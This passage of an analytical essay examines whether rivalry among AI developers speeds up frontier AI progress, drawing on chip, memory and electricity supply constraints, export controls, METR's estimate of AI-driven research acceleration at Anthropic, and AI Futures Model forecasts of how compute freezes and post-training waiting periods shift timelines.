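$$Q\propto S^{e/(1+e)}$$

Suppose a third of the spending is due to rivalry, so that companies spend 50 per cent more than they otherwise would. In 2026 that would mean about $730 billion instead of about $490 billion. The effects for several elasticities, which are illustrations and not estimates, are:

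| Elasticity of supply | Extra compute | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed pool) | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 (short run) | 10% | 37% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 (long run) | 36% | 11% |

In the short run, most of the extra money goes to higher prices, but after suppliers have had time to build, most of it buys compute.

Recent growth doesn't show how strongly the supply of AI chips responds to spending, because nobody knows how much suppliers would have built if AI companies had spent less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024, while the big cloud companies spent about 70 per cent more. Compute therefore got more than a third cheaper as spending rose, which looks as if suppliers responded very strongly. But AI chips have historically given buyers about 30 per cent more compute per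 dollar each year, and suppliers had planned many of the factories behind the 2025 chips years earlier. More recently, demand has grown faster than supply, and by May 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year.

### Advanced chips

Each AI chip requires three scarce inputs, and the scarcest one limits how many chips anyone can make. Logic wafers are the silicon discs that carry the computing circuits. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, feeds data to those circuits. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough to work at full speed.

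AI companies have been able to get more logic wafers without waiting for new factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment, whose makers AI companies could outbid. This shift may be under way at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the logic wafers for leading AI chips. Its executives reported on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, had grown 20 per cent in a quarter while smartphone revenue fell 4 per cent. Such bidding increases the supply of AI chips even if nobody makes an extra wafer. Outbidding other buyers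 gets harder as AI's share grows, and Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

New wafer capacity takes years to add. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a factory takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. An entirely new generation of technology takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production.

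Large orders have still brought some capacity forward. In July TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, citing customer demand, and promised another $100 billion for Arizona. It is also converting equipment from an older process to a newer one. *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October call by 张, reports that TSMC had added another factory in southern Taiwan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, and had moved up its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. The latest gain in Arizona is small, though, because in April TSMC had already given a date in the second half of 2027.

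Wei told analysts in July that each customer tries to tell him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". This is probably because AI companies competing for the same market each plan to win it, so their combined forecasts exceed what they can all use. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks progress on its customers' data centres, so that its chips won't sit in storage. If its estimates are good, orders that come only from rivalry will lead to fewer new factories than orders backed by paying users. In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

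A rich developer also cannot simply outbid everyone else. Wei said TSMC does not suddenly multiply its prices, because its customers could not survive that. When a supplier holds its price down, extra money mostly lengthens the queue. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Wei said in October that the shortfall was still large and that customers kept raising their orders, so he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink.

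Rivalry among chipmakers may also matter. Wei considers competitors when planning capacity, and said in October that he didn't want to leave business for others. Tesla and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have started their own chip-making project, Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could run and use the plant. If Terafab succeeds, it will be an unusually direct case of a frontier developer's owner adding to the chip supply, though Wei says there are no shortcuts in the industry.

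Packaging is the best example of supply catching up. In late 2024 and early 2025 the four US designers used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, and the shortage held back AI chips. TSMC expanded, and the designers' share fell to 80–85 per cent. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites estimates by the research firm TrendForce that the shortfall would shrink from about 20 per cent in early 2026 to about 10 per cent by the end of the year. Wei was gloomier in July, saying packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Even so, demand produced a lot of new capacity within about two years. It probably helped that packaging needs less investment, since together with testing and some other items it takes only 10–20 per cent of TSMC's budget.

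### Memory

As the packaging shortage eased, memory became the main limit. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, and all three have sold nearly everything they can produce. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's 2026 report on energy and AI, gives a lead time of one to two years for high-end memory. It also describes manufacturers as cautious about adding capacity and likely to expand existing factories modestly rather than build many new ones.

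The money has gone to the memory makers anyway. The four US designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Part of the increase bought more memory, since Nvidia's B300 chip carries twice as much as the older H200. But Wei said in July he was jealous of a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs). A margin that high suggests much of the extra spending is raising prices, as in the first rows of the table.

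High margins should eventually lead to new factories, but some customers don't want to wait. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print circuits on wafers. Rivals' money would then add to supply more directly than it does through ordinary orders. If the lines took two years to complete, they still wouldn't produce much memory before 2028, and the machines are also a bottleneck. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML, which makes the most advanced ones, had just announced an expansion for 2028.

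For the next year or so, the supply elasticity of finished AI chips is probably close to that of memory, which looks low. A chip designer who can't get more memory can't turn extra wafers into finished chips.

### Electricity and grid connections

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, so in principle they could outbid other users for power, as AI companies have outbid phone makers for wafers. Developers could afford to, because energy accounts for only about 20 per cent of data-centre capital spending. But they often can't buy an early connection to the grid. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting in connection queues worldwide, including power plants, storage and large users such as data centres. Better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of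 these projects to connect, so a regulator may be able to do more about this bottleneck than a company with a large budget.

Equipment is slow to arrive as well. *The IEA Weighs in* puts the wait at two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, but data centres were "not the direct cause". AI companies have joined a long queue, and they can't count on their own orders to shorten the wait.

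Some developers in the United States are trying to avoid the grid by building gas power plants on site. Such a plant needs turbines, and to be reliable it needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses. Developers have proposed about 70 gigawatts of on-site power, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. The IEA expects data centres to have 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030, so developers can avoid part of the queue for grid connections by paying for their own plants. Technology companies also signed about 40 per cent of corporate power purchase deals, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These long contracts can help finance new plants, but they may only secure power from existing ones.

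The IEA's forecasts suggest that rising investment has so far changed the outlook little. In 2025 the agency projected that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. A year later, after a huge rise in investment, it projected 950. It also scaled back its most ambitious near-term scenario because of physical limits. The agency sees more room for growth after 2030, partly because companies are now investing in removing these bottlenecks. These forecasts aren't a clean measure of supply, since more efficient chips reduce the need for power, but they are consistent with a low elasticity of supply in the short run and a higher one later.

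Larger expansions of compute may take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* offers a guess that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between deciding to build and having the hardware ready. On one projection, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030 if lead times stayed the same, but only around 2035 if they lengthened in this way. If that is right, it will be harder for rivalry to bring each successive expansion forward.

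### Training data

Data works differently, because several developers can train on the same public web pages. More spending can't increase the amount of text already written, but developers do compete for data that an owner will license to only one of them.

Developers can also make data, either by generating it synthetically or by building reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. Both sources can expand much faster than a chip factory, but generating synthetic text and running a model through practice tasks take compute, so a shortage of chips limits them too. People also have to design good tasks and reliable ways of scoring them. Rivalry probably leads companies to hire more people for this, but there is little public evidence on how quickly the work adds useful data. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition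 between the United States and China, describes Chinese developers as having plenty of data but too little compute, which suggests that data is not their main limit at present.

### Who loses the compute

Even with a fixed number of AI chips, rivalry could speed up progress at the frontier by moving chips to the leading developers from other companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as running smaller companies' models and choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

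OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their share has been growing. If they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and over 80 per cent after five. During that time, frontier developers could get more compute than growth in chip production alone would allow. After that, quadrupling every year would require world spending on AI infrastructure to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

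When one frontier developer rents compute to another, the frontier as a whole gains no chips, though the deal may still help progress if the new user does more with them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that SpaceX is also renting capacity to Google.

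### Competitors or paying customers

Some of the spending would happen without rivalry, because demand from paying customers is strong. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that revenue grew 48 per cent at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter of 2026.

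Cloud revenue overstates how much of this demand comes from outside the race. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so their spending to outdo each other counts as customer sales for those companies. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. It uses some of that compute to serve paying ChatGPT users and some to train its next model.

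Meta is probably the clearest case of spending to catch up. It plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, about a fifth of the four companies' total. It told investors that Muse, its AI model, is costly to run and will be profitable once it brings in enough revenue. But many of Meta's chips run its advertising and feeds, which already make money.

The big companies are also spending close to all the cash they earn, which makes the boom harder to explain by current sales alone. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending at five of them has been growing by about 70 per cent a year, against 23 per cent for their operating cash flow. The two trends cross around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in, according to Fitzgerald. Google has also promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other things. A company might spend this much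 to beat competitors, or because it expects customers to pay later. Long commitments could make suppliers more willing to build in either case.

Rivalry and customer demand are hard to separate even in principle. A company with no competitors could charge more and sell less, whereas competing developers cut prices and improve their models, which attracts users and creates a need for more chips. Some spending that meets real demand therefore still depends on rivalry. The share of total spending that depends on rivalry could conceivably be a third, or only a tenth. At a tenth, rivalry would raise spending by 11 per cent, but compute by only about 2.5 per cent with a supply elasticity of 0.3, or 8 per cent with an elasticity of 3. These figures don't show how much sooner capabilities would arrive with the extra compute.

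### Export controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China for several years. By weakening Chinese developers, the restrictions should have slowed progress in frontier AI if competition from China is pushing American developers to move faster. If the supply of chips is nearly fixed, the restrictions should have left more for everyone else.

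The controls do seem to have held China back. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in calling the current ones successful. But it also reports that executives at leading Chinese developers call the shortage of compute a main constraint. They have less reason to praise the controls, though they want to buy the chips and so may overstate the shortage.

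China has trailed the United States by an average of seven months, despite having much less compute. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, had trailed the frontier by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Anthropic attributes the small gap to talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation of American models. If distillation matters that much, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress.

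Progress at the frontier has not visibly slowed. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, a period in which the United States tightened its export controls on memory chips. But American companies also greatly increased their spending over those years, which could hide a loss of competitive pressure.

The export controls may even have given American developers more chips, because in a shortage, memory that China can't buy is available to someone else. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of it to Chinese customers that December. After new controls closed most of that market, the four US chip designers used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025. American officials apparently also think that sales to China could leave less for US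 customers. To get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chips there, an exporter must show that the sales won't reduce the chip capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

The controls probably set China back some months and had very little effect on when the frontier advanced. That is evidence against the idea that American developers need a strong Chinese competitor to keep up their pace, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still competing with one another. The frontier might still have moved faster without the controls. Anthropic argues that China would then have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. If so, Chinese companies might have released some of the record-setting models first, and American companies might have hurried to respond.

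## How far more compute or a delay moves the dates

If rivalry accounts for a third of AI companies' spending, it might give them 10 per cent more compute in the short run and 36 per cent more once suppliers have had time to expand. How much sooner capabilities would arrive depends on how much the extra compute would speed up research. Nobody can test this by experiment, so forecasters use growth models such as the AI Futures Model, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

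### How the model works

The gains from more training compute and from better methods multiply. A method that gets the same result from half the compute helps as much as doubling the compute, so researchers often combine the two into *effective compute*, which is training compute times the efficiency of the methods.

Better methods come from research, which needs labour and also experiment compute, the processing power that developers use to test ideas. Near present levels, the model's assumptions amount roughly to

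$$R\propto E^{0.4}L^{0.24}$$

where *R* is research effort, *E* is experiment compute and *L* is the number of people. The exponents are elasticities. Ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, an estimate that draws on interviews and surveys. A hundred times as many people would give only about three times the effort, because the quality of researchers matters much more than their number. This second figure is partly a guess.

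The model also assumes that good ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to keep progress steady. Meanwhile, AI gradually supplies more of the labour. At first it writes code, and later it also chooses which experiments to run, a skill the group calls *research taste*. The added labour leads to better methods and so to better AI, which then adds more labour.

AI Futures Project uses three milestones to mark how far this has gone. An *Automated Coder*, as defined in *How to pace the US frontier*, fully automates software engineering. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* automates AI research as a whole. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* beats top human experts at virtually all mental work, so it could automate nearly all white-collar jobs.

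### If compute stopped growing

In the spring of 2026, experiment compute was roughly tripling each year and the human workforce was roughly doubling. The forecasters expected growth to slow by 2030, with compute doubling each year and the workforce growing by half. At these rates, extra compute raises research effort by 30 to 55 per cent a year and extra people raise it by 10 to 20 per cent, so compute accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in effort.

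A run of the model from that spring, with Kokotajlo's parameters, gives the effect of freezing both experiment and training compute:

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The 2027 freeze makes the wait for an Automated Coder about four times as long. Growth in training compute supplies roughly half of all progress, and the freeze ends that half at once. Methods improve as fast as before at first, because developers keep the chips they had. But each year developers fall further behind the number of chips they would otherwise have had, and the improvement in methods slows towards 30 per cent of its normal rate. Over the first 12 years it averages about half its normal rate, so overall progress averages about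 a quarter of its normal rate.

The 2029 freeze delays an Automated Coder by only about a year, because there is little time for the missing chips to matter.

These baselines are out of date. In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier, and it now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, the later milestone, in 2027. A freeze at the start of 2027 would therefore come shortly before the milestone, as the 2029 freeze did in the spring calculation, and would probably delay it by closer to one year than nine.

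### The extra compute from rivalry

With an elasticity of 0.4, 10 per cent more experiment compute gives about 4 per cent more research effort, and 36 per cent more gives about 13 per cent. If rivalry accounts for only a tenth of spending, research effort rises by 1 to 3 per cent.

Developers would also use some of the extra compute for larger training runs. Suppose a milestone is one year away, and half of progress comes from training compute that grows fourfold a year and half from better methods. If training and experiments both get 10 per cent more compute from the start, the milestone arrives about 19 days early. With 36 per cent more, it arrives two months early. In the case where rivalry accounts for a tenth of spending, it arrives between five days and two weeks early. On these rough figures, a one-time increase in the stock of chips doesn't seem to move dates very far.

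Competition would matter much more if it made compute grow faster year after year. If compute tripled every year with competition but doubled without it, developers would have 3.4 times as much after three years as they would without competition. Research effort would then be about 60 per cent higher, and training runs could be over three times as large. The delays in the freeze calculation are also large because lost growth accumulates. The effect of competition therefore depends heavily on how long it has been raising investment, which a comparison of spending in a single year can't show.

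### METR's estimate at Anthropic

In the spring calculation, AI played only a small part in research. Later that year, METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that worked at the company for 11 weeks from August to October. The team examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and conducted about 15 interviews.

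METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the old pace. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

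*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is only 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to the pace of the frontier, since a single company can speed up by catching up with others.

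Public data show less sign of a doubling, since Epoch AI's index rose steadily until November. Part of the difference is that METR could include unreleased models, which outsiders can't do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but the internal models make that harder to argue.

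METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other causes had produced accelerations before. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. It attributed this to reasoning models, which people had developed mostly without AI systems doing the research.

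Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is also some evidence that sharing know-how would speed up competitors, since Anthropic evidently believes they would advance faster if they learned what it knows.

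METR is fairly independent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had reason to welcome a finding that its research was going fast, but also to fear one, because fast self-improvement invites regulation.

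### If progress feeds on itself

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has to make researchers much more than twice as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn depend on more than labour. If experiment compute is about equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's final guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

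Ten times here means that each researcher can think, read and type ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic's employees informally put the figure at about 12. Earlier in the year, during the debate over Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Self-reports may exaggerate, and Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate, so the two figures agree partly because of the assumptions Cotra chose.

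Doubling the pace of progress halves the wait for a milestone if the pace then stays constant. If the pace keeps rising, the effect is much larger. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one and doubles again each time the field makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. The next two years' worth of progress would take about nine months, the following two years' worth just over four months, and the two after that just over two months. If nothing slowed it, the pace would grow without limit within a year and a half. If each doubling needed four years' worth of progress instead, this would take almost three years. The dates are therefore very sensitive to the strength of the feedback.

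Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's numbers to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Eighty per cent of a doubling, in proportional terms, is

$$2^{0.8}\approx 1.7$$

The forecasters had not expected so large a speed-up. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the shortest forecasts in the group, and even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's parameters gave less than a 4 per cent chance of it happening by November 2026. Kokotajlo then gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters in the group expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

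Their methods give different dates. When they keep only the model runs that match the 1.7 figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters, and other simple projections range from late 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

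### Training delays and waiting periods

Using the group's model, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days.

The effect is small because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and AI systems can keep testing ideas, improving the later stages of training and preparing the next run, which starts with better methods than it would have had six weeks earlier. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. If large training runs determined the pace of progress and nothing could substitute for them, the delay could be much closer to six weeks.

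Amodei has proposed a different measure, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Two sets of estimates use the AI Futures Model:

| Measure | Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
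|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | – |

The artificial superintelligence (ASI) figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Lifland gave ranges for waits of 60 to 90 days together, so the split between those two rows is approximate. His figures for these longer waits also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

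The total delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", in Amodei's words. Häggström (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls the period far too short. Each wait delays the research that would have produced the next model, so that model comes later and its own wait starts later too.

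But the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a much more powerful AI. Six waits of 60 days come to 360 days, nearly three times the 126 that Gould and Bostock found. A 60-day rule slows research without stopping it, because during each wait researchers still have the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

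This estimate also works in reverse. If competition leads all the frontier companies to start using each new model in research two weeks sooner than they otherwise would, superintelligence arrives about five weeks earlier. That is much less than the year or two that Amodei wants, but more than the 19 days from 10 per cent more compute in the earlier example. Using new models sooner may therefore matter as much as a modest increase in chips.

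A longer wait would slow progress more. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting companies to models at least nine months old for AI research. Another of its proposals would limit experiments more directly, by requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. With the elasticity of 0.4, suddenly cutting experiment compute by 90 per cent would reduce research effort to about 40 per cent of its former level. A limit on compute slows progress immediately, whereas a waiting period has little effect at first and much more once AI contributes more to research.

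### Whether compute is a hard limit

The forecasts of very fast progress are based on the assumption that abundant AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. If testing each idea takes a long experiment on thousands of chips, AI researchers who think ten times faster may just spend the time they save waiting for results.

Economists often represent this with a formula in which one number, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace another. If labour *L* and experiment compute *E* are equally important at the start, research effort is

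$$R=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With ρ close to zero, labour can replace compute fairly easily. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcer input holds everything back. If compute stays fixed while labour grows, research speeds up by these factors:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
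| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If ρ is −1, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would only double the speed of research, and runaway progress would require more chips.

Before METR's report, the main argument against such low ceilings came from history. Over about 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew roughly a hundred-million-fold, while human labour grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the two could barely substitute for each other, labour should have become so scarce relative to compute that extra chips were almost useless, yet companies kept buying them. People who believe in the ceilings reply that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of a frontier training run. Those runs have grown too, so a company can do about as many such experiments as before, or slightly fewer. This is a good reply,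 so the history doesn't settle whether the ceilings are that low.

A thought experiment makes the ceilings look less likely. If a company had OpenAI's chips but its researchers thought ten times more slowly and were no better than OpenAI's average employee, it would presumably progress much more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be a strange coincidence for extra speed to stop helping at exactly the level of today's researchers.

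AI researchers expect compute to matter a great deal. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. They still thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. With 900 times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 2 if ρ is −1, about 5 if it is −0.4, and 30 if it is close to zero, so their estimates are compatible with most of the range. Small experiments would speed up the most, because programming takes much of their time, but some methods work only at large scale.

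METR's estimate is new evidence against the lowest ceilings. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour, without an obvious shortage of compute, rules out strong versions of the bottleneck view. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis. Davidson still thinks compute could become the limit somewhat later, which he had always considered the most plausible version of the view. Some better methods may also appear only when developers train at a new scale, so more research on existing chips would not find them.

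The evidence is weaker if experiment compute grew faster as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In this account software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

and AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to below half. Suppose software progress tripled. Without extra research compute, labour would have had to rise about sevenfold. If research compute also rose to four times its old trend, labour only had to rise by a factor of 2.4. METR's confidence that training compute does not explain the acceleration is no answer to this, since Tadepalli is talking about compute for experiments. But Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, which is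 weaker than figures for what it did.

If AI makes labour abundant and compute stays hard to replace, extra chips from rivalry speed up progress more than they used to. With ρ at −0.4 in the formula, 36 per cent more compute initially gives 16 per cent more research effort, but 24 per cent more once labour has grown tenfold. Expecting a compute bottleneck is therefore a reason to fear runaway progress less, but it also strengthens the case that competition for chips affects the pace.

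### Research judgement and the model's other assumptions

AI may also be slow to learn the parts of research that are hard to check. A company can quickly tell whether a change that worked in a small experiment still works in a larger one, so it can train AI to predict this. It is much harder to tell whether a model with a better test score is also more useful or inventive in the real world.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026, on LessWrong) changes the AI Futures Model to treat these two kinds of judgement separately. In the original model, research taste improves by three standard deviations, measured across human researchers, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the judgement that is hard to check improves at the same rate, the changed model predicts a Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027. If it improves by only half a standard deviation per year of such progress, the date becomes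 February 2029. There is very little data on this rate, yet changing it moves the result by 20 months, about five times the effect of a 60-day waiting period.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating more research tasks will bring a sudden change. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release products somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off, and the teams still need people. Narayanan expects AI to take over any job that someone can specify as a task, leaving people to do the work between tasks, which nobody can write down. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures, and Narayanan thinks AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

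METR's finding is some evidence against this, though not very strong, because it concerns how quickly the finished models improve and not just how much code people write. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which AI learns most easily. Nobody yet knows whether the ability to judge research will improve as quickly.

The AI Futures Model is also hard to trust to within a few months because it made a 1.7-fold speed-up look so unlikely. Lifland and colleagues considered several possible causes of the error, including wrong parameters and missing parts of the process, but reached no firm conclusion. The estimates for waiting periods come from the same family of models and share many of its assumptions. The reasoning behind their rough size is more reliable than the number of days. A wait that recurs with every model should slow progress more than a single delay to one training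 run while other research continues.

The AI Futures Project notes that restricting the models companies use for research has a larger effect when AI would otherwise speed up research quickly. Anyone who agrees with Narayanan would therefore expect a 60-day wait to delay powerful AI by much less than four months.

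## What happens at the frontier when one developer moves or slows

A rule that slows every leading company delays the frontier directly. When only one developer slows, the effect depends mostly on how close the next one is. Suppose the leader slows by *D* months, and the next developer is *G* months behind and carries on as before. The frontier then slips by whichever is smaller:

$$\min(D,G)$$

If the leader is three months ahead and slows by one month, the next capability arrives one month late. If it slows by six months, the second developer gets there first, and the capability arrives three months late. A longer slowdown, or even a permanent shutdown, would still delay the frontier by only three months. If the two developers are level and only one slows, there is no delay.

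If two companies are level and one of them gains three months, the frontier arrives three months sooner, but if the same company slows by three months, the frontier arrives no later. One company reacting to competition can therefore bring a date forward, while one cautious company may not be able to delay it. A follower has to gain more than *G* before it affects the frontier.

### The gaps at the end of 2026

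In November 2026 the two leading companies were almost level. Anthropic set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index with Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. By November 17 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied it, and Hong puts both models at the top of the index. Eight days is too short to train such a model, so OpenAI must have developed Astra before it could study Fable 5.2, though it may have hurried the release.

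If Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 back for six weeks and OpenAI had kept its release date, the public frontier would have been delayed by about eight days on Epoch's measure. Other tests show different gaps between the two companies' models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, second to Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, despite its poor results in software engineering.

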